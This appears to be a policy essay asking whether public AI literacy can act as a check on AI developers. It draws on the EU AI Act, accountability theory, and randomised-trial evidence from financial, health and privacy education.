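# Can public AI literacy serve as a check on AI developers?

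## AI literacy and the claim that it can restrain developers

AI literacy is the knowledge and skills that let people use artificial intelligence sensibly, judge its outputs and understand its effects on them. Examples include a schoolchild learning that a chatbot can invent facts and a nurse learning when to distrust a diagnostic tool. Governments promote AI literacy mostly for the sake of jobs and safe use. Many of them, along with educators and campaigners, also hope that people who understand AI can hold its developers (the companies that build and release AI models) to account.

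Daly (2026), in *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control*, cites a Stanford University finding that industry produced more than 90 percent of notable AI models in 2025. Daly complains that people can choose among the options on a screen but have no influence over what those options are. AI literacy lessons would be an attractive remedy if they could give people that influence, because they require no new agency or powers of inspection. Whether they can depends on what "literacy" means and on what counts as holding a company to account. European law provides a definition of literacy.

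### The duty in European law

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, defines AI literacy in Article 3(56). Bundesnetzagentur's *AI literacy*, a guidance page from the German regulator, quotes the definition as the "skills, knowledge and understanding" that allow providers, deployers and affected persons to deploy AI systems in an informed way and become aware of AI's opportunities, risks and possible harms. The Act calls developers "providers". A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its work, such as a hospital or an employer. The consolidated text in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* excludes from that category anyone who uses AI for a "personal non-professional activity". Someone at home who asks a chatbot about a rash is therefore neither a provider nor a deployer, and the definition covers them, if at all, as an affected person.

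Recital 20, as reproduced in Holistic AI's *Recital 20*, lists "to enable democratic control" as one purpose of AI literacy, along with gaining the benefits of AI and protecting fundamental rights, health and safety. Recitals are the numbered reasons at the start of an EU law; they guide its interpretation but impose no duties. The recital does not explain how literacy would lead to democratic control. Under the recital, affected persons should know how decisions made with the help of AI will affect them. A rejected loan applicant might then learn that a scoring system had played a part, but would still not know how the developer had tested the system or how to get it changed.

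Article 4 makes some of this an obligation, which legislators loosened in 2026. The original version required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure sufficient AI literacy among their staff. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, requires them only to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy" among staff and others who operate or use AI systems on their behalf. They need not guarantee any specific level of literacy in any individual. In recital 8 of the amending regulation, legislators explained that a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller enterprises in particular.

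According to the Bundesnetzagentur, an organisation does not need a standard course, a certificate or an AI officer. But the regulator advises keeping records, because a lack of literacy may count as a breach of the duty of care if harm results. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) notes that deployers of high-risk systems still face more specific competence and training requirements under Article 26(2).

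All of this concerns staff and contractors, not the public. A bank must do something about its loan officers' understanding of AI, and must consider loan applicants when it does so, but it need not teach the applicants anything. The amended article also gives the Commission and the member states the role of helping organisations train their people. Under recital 20, the European Artificial Intelligence Board should help the Commission promote public awareness. The training requirement is a reasonable workplace rule, and a loan officer who spots a bad score protects the applicant. But it is a peculiar route to democratic control, because the organisations that the public would control choose the lessons, teach them to their own employees and don't have to achieve any particular result.

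### The case for literacy as public power

People who seriously argue that AI literacy can restrain developers mean something more ambitious than staff training. In *We must act on AI literacy to protect public power*, an essay for the Joseph Rowntree Foundation, a British charity, Duarte and Kherroubi Garcia begin with the quality of public debate. They argue that people who lack facts about AI rely on science fiction instead, which makes it easier for anyone with the money and skill to promote a convenient story. Their evidence includes a 2023 British government survey that asked people to pick the greatest risks of AI from a list of nine. Job losses came top with 45 percent, followed by the loss of human creativity and problem-solving skills with 35 percent and the loss of human control over AI with 34 percent. Environmental damage was not on the list, so respondents could not choose it.

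The example does not quite fit the argument because the survey's designers left the environment off the list, and a better informed respondent would have faced the same nine options. Duarte and Kherroubi Garcia also treat the prominence of existential risk as a symptom of marketing and lobbying, a judgement many AI researchers would dispute. Before literacy can direct public pressure, someone has to decide what a literate person ought to worry about, and the people who teach AI literacy disagree about that.

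Duarte and Kherroubi Garcia also argue that people who can question data and recognise the limits of AI make better decisions as consumers, union members and users of public services, that some of them go on to build movements, and that movements win legal challenges. They name two victories in Britain, where the Home Office dropped a discriminatory algorithm and the government reversed its use of an algorithm to grade A-levels, the main school-leaving exams, during the Covid-19 pandemic. In both cases a powerful body changed its conduct, but that body was a public authority using an algorithm, and public authorities already answer to courts and voters. Neither case involved a company deciding how to train or release a model. Duarte and Kherroubi Garcia also report that Britain has had no nationwide AI literacy initiative, so a national programme of lessons cannot have produced these victories.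 Their evidence that teaching affects civic life is a study in which a media literacy programme strengthened adolescents' intention to take part, from which they "suppose" that AI literacy could do something similar.

The American research institute Data & Society shares the goal but argues in *Building Civic Strength for an AI Era* (2026) that "mere" literacy is not enough. It objects, among other things, that the idea shifts blame onto individuals. Its alternative, AI Civics, would teach people how to use the civic powers they already have. For example, workers can bargain collectively over AI in the workplace, residents can contest permits for data centres, and parents and students can press schools over what they buy. The institute was encouraged by public events it held with the New York Public Library in autumn 2025, where many attendees, including daily AI users, wanted ways to act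 together. It is looking for partners, such as libraries and parent groups, to write local curricula with it until 2029.

This argument is stronger than an appeal to understanding alone because it identifies people who can refuse something. A union can hold out for a contract clause, and a council can deny a permit. But most of these powers affect the developer indirectly. A school district can deny a company a sale by rejecting its product, but doing so does not show the district how the company tested the model or delay the model's release to everyone else.

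The Government of Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) promises to make Canadians "informed participants" in a society that uses AI, with a voice in how their workplaces adopt it and in public debates about its role. The strategy's figures suggest a more commercial motive. A study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne ranked Canada 44th of 47 countries for AI training and literacy, and 42nd for trust in AI systems. The government calls low literacy and low trust "the binding constraints" when discussing the slow uptake of AI, and it wants the share of businesses using AI to rise from 12 percent to 60 percent by 2034. It plans free entry-level courses, as well as literacy material and access to AI agents for a million post-secondary students. It relies on specialists to examine the models themselves. It will spend 50 million dollars on expanding the Canadian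 AI Safety Institute, whose work is to include evaluating models, and will create a certification scheme to mark products as trustworthy.

### Three aims under one word

Much of the confusion about AI literacy arises because the term covers using AI well, protecting oneself from it and governing the companies that build it. Asking whose conduct has to change helps separate these meanings.

AI literacy can teach people to use AI well, to protect themselves, or to help govern AI. Only the last aim bears on the claim that literacy restrains developers. People who learn to use AI well improve their own work and become more capable customers for the developer. People who learn to protect themselves, for example by checking a legal citation before relying on it or keeping their medical records out of a chatbot, are better off, but the product stays the same and the next user meets the same flaw.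 Governing changes what the developer does, which also benefits people who never took a course.

Courses labelled as civic education can still fail to teach pupils to scrutinise AI developers. The Fulcrum's *We’re teaching kids to use AI for jobs* (2026) argues that schools should prepare pupils to question AI as citizens, by which it means questioning outputs, verifying claims and thinking critically. These are good habits, but they are largely self-protection, since a pupil could check every answer a chatbot gave and learn nothing about why the company judged it fit for release. Teaching self-protection may even conflict with the aim of restraining developers, because someone who is good at working around a product's errors has less reason to complain about them.

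### What counts as a check

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Mark Bovens's 2007 article about European government, gives a standard account of accountability. It defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which is whoever the actor must answer to, such as a parliament, a court, an auditor or sometimes a journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. By this test, an arrangement is a check on a developer if someone outside the company can get information about what it does, judge that information against a standard and impose consequences.

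A company that publishes what it likes when it likes is not giving an account, because the information has to be provided under an obligation. Bovens also considers transparency insufficient by itself, since it does not necessarily lead any particular forum to scrutinise the information released. Judgement requires a standard to judge by. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, lists such a standard among five elements that must all be present. Bovens is less strict about consequences. The possibility of a sanction is enough, bad publicity can serve as one, and the forum need not impose it in person. An ombudsman, for example, can expose a failure and leave parliament to act on it.

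The public does not have to check developers alone. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) treats developers as the actors and regulators as the forum, with the public as a third party that often exerts influence through the courts. Bovens counts accountability as only one kind of control, alongside laws and orders that direct conduct in advance. Voters who demand such laws are exercising the "democratic control" of recital 20 even if they never examine a developer's conduct themselves. Their demand produces a check when the resulting law lets someone inspect and punish developers.

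Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies the same three parts to AI and argues that there is no accountability without the last, a sanction. In his example, the market imposes one on makers of networking equipment, who submit their products to compatibility tests because customers will not buy a Wi-Fi hotspot that works with only some of their devices. He finds that neither market pressure nor the law is strong enough to do the same reliably for AI. Hotspot buyers can notice a failed connection without any education in radio protocols, but many faults in an AI model are less obvious, and AI literacy would have to enable the public to recognize them.

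### The chain from lesson to company

Suppose a developer releases a chatbot that tells users what they want to hear, because flattered users come back. AI literacy can check that decision only if five things happen in order.

1. Lesson: a course teaches people that chatbots can flatter, and that the developer has some choice in the matter.
2. Retained knowledge: they still know this a year later, when the chatbot praises a bad business plan.
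3. Changed behaviour: they do something about the company, such as switching to a rival, complaining or supporting a candidate who promises rules.
4. Combined pressure: enough of them do so, in the same direction and at about the same time, for the company to notice a cost.
5. Company response: the company changes the chatbot, and not just its advertising.

The losses at each link multiply. Suppose a course reaches 100,000 people, 60 percent of them retain the point, and 20 percent of those act on it. That leaves 12,000 people, or 0.012 percent of the customers of a chatbot with 100 million users, and some of them will switch chatbots while others write to a legislator. But 12,000 members of one organisation can put far more pressure on a developer than 12,000 strangers, so the fourth link has to be considered separately from the third.

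The chain may also have a shortcut. Bovens describes how school inspectors in the Netherlands and Britain put their reports online, where parents could compare schools. There was little evidence that the detailed reports led many parents to change schools or complain, yet head teachers increasingly felt obliged to account for themselves in public because parents might act. If developers responded similarly, a modest amount of public understanding could have more effect than the arithmetic suggests. However, the parents had inspectors to gather the facts for them and publish them in a form that allowed comparison.

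The best evidence on the early links comes from randomised trials, which assign people by chance to receive a programme or go without. For example, a running club with 400 applicants and 200 places might fill them by lottery. Without the lottery, the keenest runners might get in first, and the effect of their keenness could be mistaken for the effect of the club. Three months later, the members run five kilometres in 29 minutes on average, and the applicants who missed out take 30. To compare that gain with gains measured in dollars or test marks, researchers divide it by the standard deviation (SD), the usual spread of the outcome between people. If the SD is five minutes, the effect size is 0.2 SD, and if times follow a bell curve, the average member is faster than about 58 percent of those who missed out. An effect size applies only to the outcome measured, so a large effect on a quiz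 the day after a course is weak evidence of how people will behave a year later. Trials can test what people learn, remember and do, but nobody can assign an informed electorate by lottery, so evidence on combined pressure and the company's response has to come mainly from what customers and voters have achieved.

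## What financial education changes and how long it lasts

Courses in AI literacy are too new for anyone to know what people will remember of them in nine years. Schools, employers and charities have taught people about money for much longer, and researchers have tested the results in dozens of randomised trials. The reasoning behind financial education is similar to that behind AI literacy. Mortgages, pensions and loans had become harder to understand, and governments hoped that better informed customers would cope. According to *Financial Education Affects Financial Knowledge and Downstream Behaviors* (Kaiser, Lusardi and colleagues, 2020), national policies on financial education aim to reach more than five billion people in sixty countries. Saving for retirement is very different from disciplining a company, but the trials give some idea of how much of a lesson people remember and how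 much they act on.

### Two estimates of the effect

*Financial Literacy, Financial Education and Downstream Financial Behaviors* (Fernandes, Lynch and Netemeyer, 2013) is the first systematic meta-analysis of this research, covering 201 studies from 168 papers. In 90 of the studies, people received financial education and researchers looked at what they did afterwards. In the other 111, researchers quizzed people about finance and checked whether those with high scores managed their money better.

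Fernandes and colleagues expressed every result as a correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1 and is zero when two things are unrelated. Squaring r gives the share of the variance in people's financial behaviour that is associated with their education or quiz scores. For financial education, r was .032, or about 0.1 percent of the variance. In the 15 randomised trials, r was only .009, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −.004 to .022, which includes zero. Quiz scores had a much stronger relationship with behaviour, with an r of .134, or 1.8 percent of the variance.

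Financial education had little effect even on knowledge. In the 12 papers that measured both knowledge and behaviour, it explained 0.44 percent of the variance in knowledge, compared with 2.25 percent for science and mathematics teaching in an earlier review.

After many new studies had appeared, Kaiser and colleagues revisited the question using only randomised trials. Across 76 trials with more than 160,000 participants, financial education improved behaviour by an average of 0.10 standard deviations and knowledge by 0.20.

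To compare the two papers, r has to become an effect size in standard deviations, d. For a trial with two groups of about equal size, the formula is

d = 2r / √(1 − r²)

When r is small, the square root is nearly 1, so d is about twice r. The r of .009 from the early randomised trials therefore becomes 0.018 SD.

| Evidence | r | Variance explained | Effect in SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fernandes and colleagues: behaviour, 15 randomised trials | .009 | 0.01% | 0.018 |
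| Fernandes and colleagues: behaviour, all 90 studies of education | .032 | 0.1% | 0.064 |
| Kaiser and colleagues: behaviour, 64 randomised trials | .050 | 0.25% | 0.10 |
| Fernandes and colleagues: knowledge, 12 papers | .066 | 0.44% | 0.13 |
| Kaiser and colleagues: knowledge, 50 randomised trials | .101 | 1.0% | 0.20 |

In randomised trials that measured behaviour, the newer estimate of the effect is more than five times the older one. Most of the increase comes from the additional trials. When Kaiser and colleagues kept the older method, which assumes that every programme has the same true effect, the larger set of trials gave 0.065 SD. Allowing the true effect to differ between programmes raised the estimate to 0.10 SD. That is surely the better assumption, since the programmes ranged from a brochure to intensive classroom teaching, but it also gives more weight to small trials, and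 Fernandes and colleagues had noticed that smaller studies tended to report larger effects. Kaiser and colleagues still found a positive average after correcting for journals' tendency to publish striking results. They also found four errors in how the earlier paper had recorded its randomised trials, and could not reproduce its result exactly.

They also object to "variance explained" as a measure, because squaring a small number makes it look negligible. The running club in the previous section took a minute off its members' times, an effect of 0.2 SD that most runners would be glad of. It would explain only 1 percent of the variance in running times, because age, weight and training account for so much of the rest. Kaiser and colleagues give the example of education programmes in developing countries with a median effect of 0.13 SD. Such a programme explains less than half a percent of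 the variance in test results, yet a review they cite estimates that it is worth 0.6 to 0.9 years of ordinary schooling.

The objection is right about the measure, but 0.10 SD is still not a large effect. If outcomes follow a bell curve, an average person who took the course does better than about 54 percent of those who did not, compared with 50 percent if the course had no effect. The median cost was about $23 per participant in the 20 papers that reported costs, so even a modest improvement in people's finances may be worth the money. Such courses are harder to justify as a check on a company, because slightly better informed customers may not cost the company anything.

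### Why people who know more behave better

In the quiz studies, people who know more about finance manage their money better, so one would expect teaching to have a larger effect than it does in the studies of teaching.

Fernandes and colleagues suspected that researchers had left out traits that produce both the knowledge and the behaviour. Someone who likes to plan ahead will probably read about pensions and also pay into one. Quiz scores would then predict who saves even if the knowledge had no effect on saving, and teaching an impulsive spender the answers would not make him plan ahead.

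Fernandes and colleagues tested this in two surveys of American adults, one of 543 people and one of a nationally representative sample of 506. Respondents answered 13 questions on subjects such as inflation, bonds and credit card interest, and reported on five financial behaviours, including whether they had an emergency fund and whether they had bounced cheques or paid their cards late. Adjusting for demographic differences, quiz scores predicted all five behaviours in both surveys. When the analysis also included numeracy, tendency to plan, confidence in searching for financial information and willingness to take investment risks, quiz scores predicted only one of the five behaviours in the first survey and two in the second.

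Knowledge may still matter despite this result. The surveys measured people only once, and learning about finance may itself make people more confident and more inclined to plan. If so, knowledge works through those traits, and adjusting for them hides a real effect. Fernandes and colleagues accept that their data cannot settle the question. They also offer a less discouraging explanation, which is that a quiz measures what people have learned over a lifetime, while a course adds about ten hours to that. They compare this to advertising, where one advertisement may do very little but years of them may have a large effect. But nobody had tested whether financial lessons add up in the same way, or what it would cost to provide enough of them.

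The same problem would affect a survey finding that people who understand AI complain more about its developers. They may have been more inclined to complain before they learned about AI, and a course for everyone else would not necessarily produce more complaints.

### How quickly the effects fade

Fernandes and colleagues concluded that even long courses have negligible effects on behaviour 20 months or more after they end, based on how the size of each effect varied with the hours of teaching and the months before behaviour was measured. Longer courses had larger effects at first, but these faded faster. The researchers estimated that one hour of teaching immediately before a decision had as much effect as 12 hours ten months earlier.

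If AI literacy fades that fast, pupils would lose nearly all of what a school course taught them before they first voted. But the estimate is weak because only 29 papers reported the delay. When Kaiser and colleagues fitted the same kind of model to 419 estimates from 52 trials, the results were too uncertain to show any clear pattern of decay.

Kaiser and colleagues also grouped the trials by how long after the programme researchers measured its effects. The average effect on behaviour was 0.099 SD within six months and 0.071 SD at six months or longer. It was 0.088 SD in trials that waited at least a year, 0.065 SD after 18 months and 0.057 SD after two years. The two-year figure is about 40 percent below the first one, though still distinguishable from zero. Only seven trials waited that long, and Kaiser and colleagues do not think they can rule out either a lasting effect or one close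 to zero. The comparison is also between different programmes, and the organisations that run serious courses may be the ones that pay for long follow-ups.

The effect on knowledge fell more sharply, from 0.23 SD within six months to 0.14 SD later. None of the 76 trials tested knowledge more than 18 months after teaching ended. On this evidence, effects on behaviour probably shrink, but the claim that they vanish within two years looks too strong.

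### Brazil, Peru and Uganda

Since then, researchers have gone back to the participants of three large trials after five, seven and nine years. The longest follow-up comes from Brazil, where 892 state high schools took part in 2010 and 2011. Half of them, chosen at random, received textbooks and teacher training, and taught personal finance for 17 months within subjects such as mathematics and history. At first, pupils who took the course scored a quarter of a standard deviation higher on a test of financial proficiency and were more likely to save and to keep a budget. But they also used expensive credit more and fell behind on repayments more often.

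Bruhn, Garber and colleagues (2024), in *The Long-Term Impact of High School Financial Education*, traced about 16,000 of the pupils in the records of Brazil's central bank five to nine years later and found that the effect on borrowing had reversed. Among former pupils who had not taken the course, 23 percent had credit card debt, 11 percent used overdrafts and 15 percent had late loan repayments. The course lowered these shares by 1.4, 0.9 and 0.9 percentage points. The reductions in credit card debt and overdraft use were as large after eight or nine years as after five to seven. Bruhn and colleagues suggest that the pupils tried expensive credit after hearing about it in class, found it a bad idea while the sums were small, and avoided it once they had more to lose, but they have no data to test this explanation.

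The Brazilian results show that the effects of school lessons don't always fade to nothing, and they don't rely on self-reported behaviour. But the effects are very small. The changes in debt and late payment were about 0.03 standard deviations, roughly a third of the average effect that Kaiser and colleagues found, even though the Brazilian course was much longer than most. Because interest rates on both kinds of credit were above 250 percent a year, even changes this small may have spared some families a good deal of trouble.

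The pattern in Peru was different. Frisancho (2018), in *The Impact of School-Based Financial Education on High School Students*, found that lessons raised pupils' financial skills by 0.15 SD, but credit records at that stage showed no effect on what they did with their money. Frisancho, García and colleagues (2025), in *Lasting Lessons*, examined data on nearly 60,000 people seven years after the programme. Those who had received the lessons owed 7.2 percent more in total than those who had not, and their average loan was 7.8 percent larger. They repaid just as reliably and borrowed on slightly better terms. Pupils who had done well at school gained more access to credit than the others.

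The course in Brazil led people to borrow less and the one in Peru led them to borrow more, but the kind of debt helps reconcile these results. In Brazil the reduction was concentrated in credit cards and overdrafts, and in Peru the extra borrowing came with a move away from revolving credit, such as credit card debt. Former pupils in both countries seem to have become somewhat choosier about how they borrowed. Yet anyone who had defined success beforehand as "less debt" would have called Brazil a success and Peru a failure. People who teach AI literacy face the same difficulty if they hope it will push the public in a particular direction.

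The trial in Uganda directly tested what people remembered, which neither set of credit records can show. Horn, Jamison and colleagues randomly assigned 240 church youth clubs to four groups (*Five-year impacts of group-based financial education and savings promotion for Ugandan youth*, 2022). One received a 15-hour course over ten weeks, one received access to a shared savings account, one received both, and one received neither.

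After a year, members of the clubs that took the course knew more about finance than the others, by 0.16 to 0.17 SD. After five years, that difference was close to zero, but their savings were still at least 0.10 SD higher on an index of several measures, and their incomes were about 15 to 20 percent higher than those of members of clubs that had received nothing. Members of clubs that had received only the account showed no measurable gain in financial knowledge at any point, but their savings and incomes also rose.

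In an earlier version of the paper, Horn, Jamison and colleagues (2020) concluded that a change in knowledge was "unnecessary" for lasting effects. The later version is rightly more cautious. The estimates of both the loss of knowledge and the gains in savings have wide margins of error. Scores also rose slightly over the five years in the clubs that had received nothing, so some of the gap may have closed because those clubs caught up. A test of textbook facts could also miss more practical understanding. Horn and colleagues looked for other explanations, such as greater patience, harder work or early investment in a small business, and found hints of the last two but nothing decisive.

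### What this does to the second link

The evidence from Uganda suggests that people can act on what a course taught them even after they forget it, contrary to the assumption behind the chain in the previous section. A lesson or a bank account can start a habit that continues after the lesson is forgotten. Horn and colleagues borrow the economist Milton Friedman's comparison to a skilled billiard player, who makes shots as if he knew the physics but could not pass an exam in it. Someone who joined a union or a campaign after a course on AI might likewise stay a member long after forgetting how a language model works.

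But the habits that lasted in these trials all benefit the person who has them. A saver keeps the money, and a borrower who avoids an overdraft at 265 percent saves the interest. A customer who gives up a convenient chatbot because its developer tested it badly gains very little, and if the developer improves, most of the benefit goes to other people. There is less reason to expect this behavior to last once the knowledge behind it has faded. The account-only clubs also suggest that giving people something they can use may do as much as teaching them.

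### Teaching at the right moment, defaults and rules

Fernandes and colleagues recommend "just-in-time" financial education, which reaches people when they are about to make the decision it concerns. A couple choosing a mortgage this month have a reason to listen to an explanation of mortgages and can use it before they forget it. The teaching could come from a coach, or from software that narrows the choice to a few safe options and explains how they differ. The researchers also suggest teaching people to plan and to seek out information, since those traits predicted behaviour better than knowledge of bonds and compound interest did.

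This advice relies on their estimate of decay, which later trials have weakened, and the Brazilian pupils took their course years before much of the borrowing it influenced. But they also took it around the time most of them were starting to use banks. Bruhn and colleagues found that 6 percent of pupils had a bank account before high school and 79 percent had one two years after leaving.

For many decisions, Fernandes and colleagues see more promise in changing how the choice is set up than in educating the person who makes it. If an employer enrols all its staff in a pension unless they opt out, even people who never think about pensions will save. Such defaults work best when nearly everyone needs the same thing. Where needs differ, people have to know enough to choose for themselves, and just-in-time education may help them. A cooling-off law, which lets buyers cancel within a set period,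 protects people who make a rare purchase that neither they nor a teacher could have foreseen. Fraud is harder to protect against, because lessons seldom arrive in time and victims may not discover the loss until any cooling-off period has passed.

Just-in-time education has to be tied to a decision the learner is about to make, such as which chatbot to use or which parliamentary candidate to vote for. The public has no decision to make when a developer decides that a model is ready for release, so there is no good time for a lesson.

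### Willis's case against relying on education

In *Against Financial Literacy Education*, law professor Lauren Willis goes further and argues for replacing the search for effective financial education with a search for better policies. She objects to what she calls "regulation through education" because it puts the blame for financial trouble on people for not having learned enough, and deflects demands to regulate the market. She points out that people generally don't act as their own doctors or lawyers, and sees no better reason for them to be their own financial experts. For some consumers, education also seems to raise confidence without raising ability, which leads them to worse decisions.

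In *The Financial Education Fallacy* (2011), Willis thinks the world might not be better even if financial education worked. Educating everyone effectively would take enormous amounts of time and money, intrude on people's privacy and, she argues, reduce their autonomy. Her alternatives, in *Financial Education* (2012), include better mathematics skills, financial advice, automatic saving, and up-front penalties that put people off particularly harmful products.

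Part of Willis's argument is now out of date. She wrote in 2011 that research had not demonstrated a causal chain from financial education to behaviour that leaves people better off. The trials that Kaiser and colleagues pooled now provide evidence for much of that chain, and the courses whose costs are known were mostly cheap. But her concern about blame and deflection does not depend on how well the courses work, and Brazil illustrates it. Seventeen months of lessons there reduced overdraft use by less than one percentage point. In 2020 the central bank capped overdraft interest at 152 percent a year, down from an average of 265. The cap applied whether or not borrowers had taken a course, although banks could still charge a small fee for keeping an overdraft available.

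Willis still sees a role for financial education. In *Finance-Informed Citizens, Citizen-Informed Finance* (2017), she proposes that it should prepare people to shape the financial system through civic engagement, much as Data & Society proposes for AI. The trials did not test this idea. Kaiser and colleagues counted only borrowing, saving, budgeting, buying insurance and sending money abroad, so their results don't show whether a lesson on overdrafts makes people more likely to demand a cap on overdraft fees.

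## What health, privacy and security training changes

In the pooled trials of financial education, knowledge improved about twice as much as behaviour. Researchers in health, privacy and computer security have found a similar gap, and some can measure it better because they have records of what people did, such as hospital records of who came for a cancer test or an employer's records of who clicked on a fake email. These records are more reliable than people's own accounts of their habits. A nurse may know how to spot a fraudulent email, tell a researcher that she always checks, and still click on one at the end of a long shift.

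### Health: more knowledge, and sometimes healthier habits

Health literacy is the ability to find, understand, judge and use information about health. *What are the benefits and risks of health literacy interventions for migrants?*, a review from Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence, covers 34 randomised trials with 8,249 participants, all in high-income countries. Group courses in health skills may have raised general health literacy by 0.48 standard deviations, but they had little or no effect on health behaviour. Videos and similar material probably improved people's understanding of depression, again with little effect on behaviour. Simpler medical instructions helped people understand what they were told, but did not noticeably improve how well they took their medicines.

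By contrast, self-management programmes, which combine group teaching with personal support over a longer period, may have slightly improved health behaviour while adding little to knowledge, compared with no programme. The evidence is limited (three trials with 514 people for behaviour and two with 321 for knowledge), but the result is similar to that of the Ugandan youth clubs, whose members kept saving after their knowledge had faded.

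These results come from the first six weeks after a programme ended. The reviewers had low or moderate confidence in them and asked for larger studies that follow people for more than six months. Only two of the 34 trials looked for possible harms, such as anxiety.

*Establishing the efficacy of interventions to improve health literacy and health behaviours* (Walters, Leslie and colleagues, 2020) is more encouraging about behaviour. It covers 22 controlled studies of adults, with 10,997 participants, and health literacy improved in at least some respect in 15 of them. Only eight studies measured behaviour, such as diet, smoking or exercise, and in seven of those the people who took the programme did better than the comparison group. But these counts don't show how large the improvements were, and Walters and colleagues judged 18 of the 22 studies to be at high risk of bias. Nine studies took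 their last measurements as soon as the programme ended, and none measured anything later than six months after that.

The most striking result in their review comes from a trial with 560 Korean American women. Community health workers taught one group about cancer screening in a single session of up to two hours, then phoned them every month for six months and helped them navigate the health system. Based on medical records, the odds of having had a mammogram were 18.5 times as high in this group as in the comparison group (95 percent confidence interval 9.2 to 37.4). This is a very large effect on observed behaviour, but it is hard to credit to literacy because the women also received monthly calls and help with the health system.

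In another trial, 155 Hispanic adults in the United States took either a standard English course or a 36-hour one with lessons on heart health. The heart lessons improved both health literacy and reported diet and exercise, but the two gains were not correlated. None of the 22 studies tested whether better literacy caused the changes in behaviour. Personal contact, encouragement or the company of other learners may account for some of the change.

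AI literacy campaigners also want something close to what health educators call "critical" health literacy, which includes acting with others, socially and politically, to change the conditions that make people ill. Only four of the 22 programmes clearly taught it. Three of these produced no significant gain in health literacy, the fourth had inconclusive results, and none of the four measured behaviour. After decades of health education, researchers have barely begun to test whether lessons lead people to put pressure on institutions.

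Digital health literacy is the part of this field closest to AI literacy. *Effectiveness of eHealth literacy interventions* (Barbati, Maranesi and colleagues, 2025) covers 15 studies, nearly all of which used an eight-statement questionnaire on which people rate their own ability to find and judge health information online. Participants scored 3.62 points higher than comparison groups on a scale from 8 to 40. When Barbati and colleagues left out two unusually large results from a single Turkish trial, the difference fell to 1.84 points, or about a quarter of a standard deviation. That figure probably still includes one trial twice, because two of the six sets of results have the same numbers of HIV patients and identical starting scores.

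A higher score may mean that people have become more able, or only more confident. A few studies followed people for six or twelve months. In one, 466 older Americans rated themselves at 19.9 points before a four-week course, 33.4 at the end and 32.1 six months later. Their confidence lasted, but everyone in the study took a version of the course, so there was no untrained group to compare them with.

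The evidence on children is even thinner. SBU, the Swedish agency that assesses research on health and social care, identified 72 systematic reviews published since 2020 for *Interventions to Promote Health Literacy in Children, Adolescents and Supporting Adults* (2025), and found only 18 reliable enough to use. Two of those, one on mental health lessons in schools and one on training for teachers on physical activity, supported conclusions about whether the interventions worked. None of the 18 covered digital media and health.

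### Privacy: a habit that takes one decision

*Online privacy concerns and privacy management* (Baruh et al., 2017) combined 166 studies from 34 countries, with 75,269 participants. People who knew more about online privacy, or worried more about it, were more likely to take steps to protect it. But those who worried more were no less likely to use social networks. Like the correlations between financial quiz scores and saving, these correlations don't show that knowledge changes behaviour.

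In some experiments, training has had the opposite of its intended effect. Boerman, Strycharz and Smit (2023), in *How Can We Increase Privacy Protection Behavior?*, describe two in which adults learned about the technology and law of data collection. The lessons made the problem seem less serious to them, so they saw less reason to refuse cookies (the small files websites use to recognise visitors) or turn off personalised content. People who understand a risk may feel more in control of it than they are.

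Boerman and colleagues therefore tried practical training. In November 2020 they randomly assigned 1,000 Dutch adults to eight groups, which saw different combinations of three messages or none. One message described threats to privacy, and another was meant to overcome people's weariness with the subject. The third was the training, which showed step by step how to turn off personalised advertising, accept only necessary cookies and install software that blocks trackers. Participants reported how often they did 11 things to protect their privacy, on a scale from 1 (never) to 6 (always). Of the original group, 799 answered again two weeks later and 465 a third time two months later.

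Training worked best at getting people to block trackers and take similar measures. On a scale where 2 means "yearly" and 3 means "monthly", the average score of trained participants rose from 2.15 to 2.66 by the last survey, while the average for the rest rose from 2.13 to 2.36, so the improvement was modest. Trained participants also refused cookies more often after two weeks, but this effect had gone by the last survey. Boerman and colleagues point out that people need to install a blocker only once but have to refuse cookies on every new website. That is a plausible explanation, although it does not explain why training had a clear effect on deleting cookies and browser history in the last survey but not after two weeks.

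All these figures are self-reported. Boerman and colleagues call refusing cookies "actual" behaviour, but they relied on what participants told them, and nobody checked whether the blocker was on participants' computers. The two-week questionnaire also began with a shortened version of the lesson, so participants described their habits just after being reminded of good ones.

The message about threats did not make people more worried, probably because they were worried already. Their agreement that companies collect, use and share their data averaged about 6 out of 7, but their confidence in protecting themselves averaged only about 4.5. For this group at least, more warnings would have added little, and instructions were more useful.

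### Why skilled users still cannot manage consent

Privacy law often relies on consent, which leaves users to decide whether each company's terms are acceptable, but few read them. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2020), Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch invited 543 university students to join a fictitious social network. Three quarters of the students skipped its privacy policy. The others spent an average of 73 seconds on a text that would take about half an hour to read. In the terms of service, 98 percent of the students missed clauses including one that required them to give up their first-born child as payment.

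Most people also don't know the rules that apply when they haven't read the terms. *Americans Can't Consent to Companies' Use of Their Data* (Turow et al., 2023) tested about 2,000 American adults on 17 true-or-false statements about how companies collect and use data. About 77 percent got nine or fewer right, while random guessing would average 8.5.

A good course could raise those scores, but even someone who got all 17 right would not have time to read the privacy policies of every service she uses. At half an hour each, the policies of 200 services would take 100 hours, and companies revise them. She would also have to work out what a company could infer by combining her data with data from other sources, and what a future buyer might do with it. Skill doesn't help much with this, because the policy seldom contains the answer. If she dislikes a clause, she usually has to accept the whole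 policy or do without the service. Even if she does without it, the company may get her phone number from the address books of friends who use it.

### Information against changed defaults

Defaults can work for privacy as they do for pensions. For example, a social network can keep new profiles private until their owners decide otherwise. Defaults are therefore worth comparing with information as a way to change what people disclose.

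*Privacy nudges for disclosure of personal information* (Ioannou, Tussyadiah and colleagues, 2021) compared types of nudge using 54 papers. A nudge changes how people encounter a choice without removing any of the options. Nudges that gave people information had an average effect of 0.18 SD (95 percent confidence interval 0.06 to 0.31). Defaults had a larger average effect of 0.41 SD (0.24 to 0.59), but the differences between the types of nudge were not statistically significant, so Ioannou and colleagues decline to rank them. They are right to be careful, since their list of 84 nudges includes only four defaults and one training course, and they saw signs that researchers had left weaker results unpublished.

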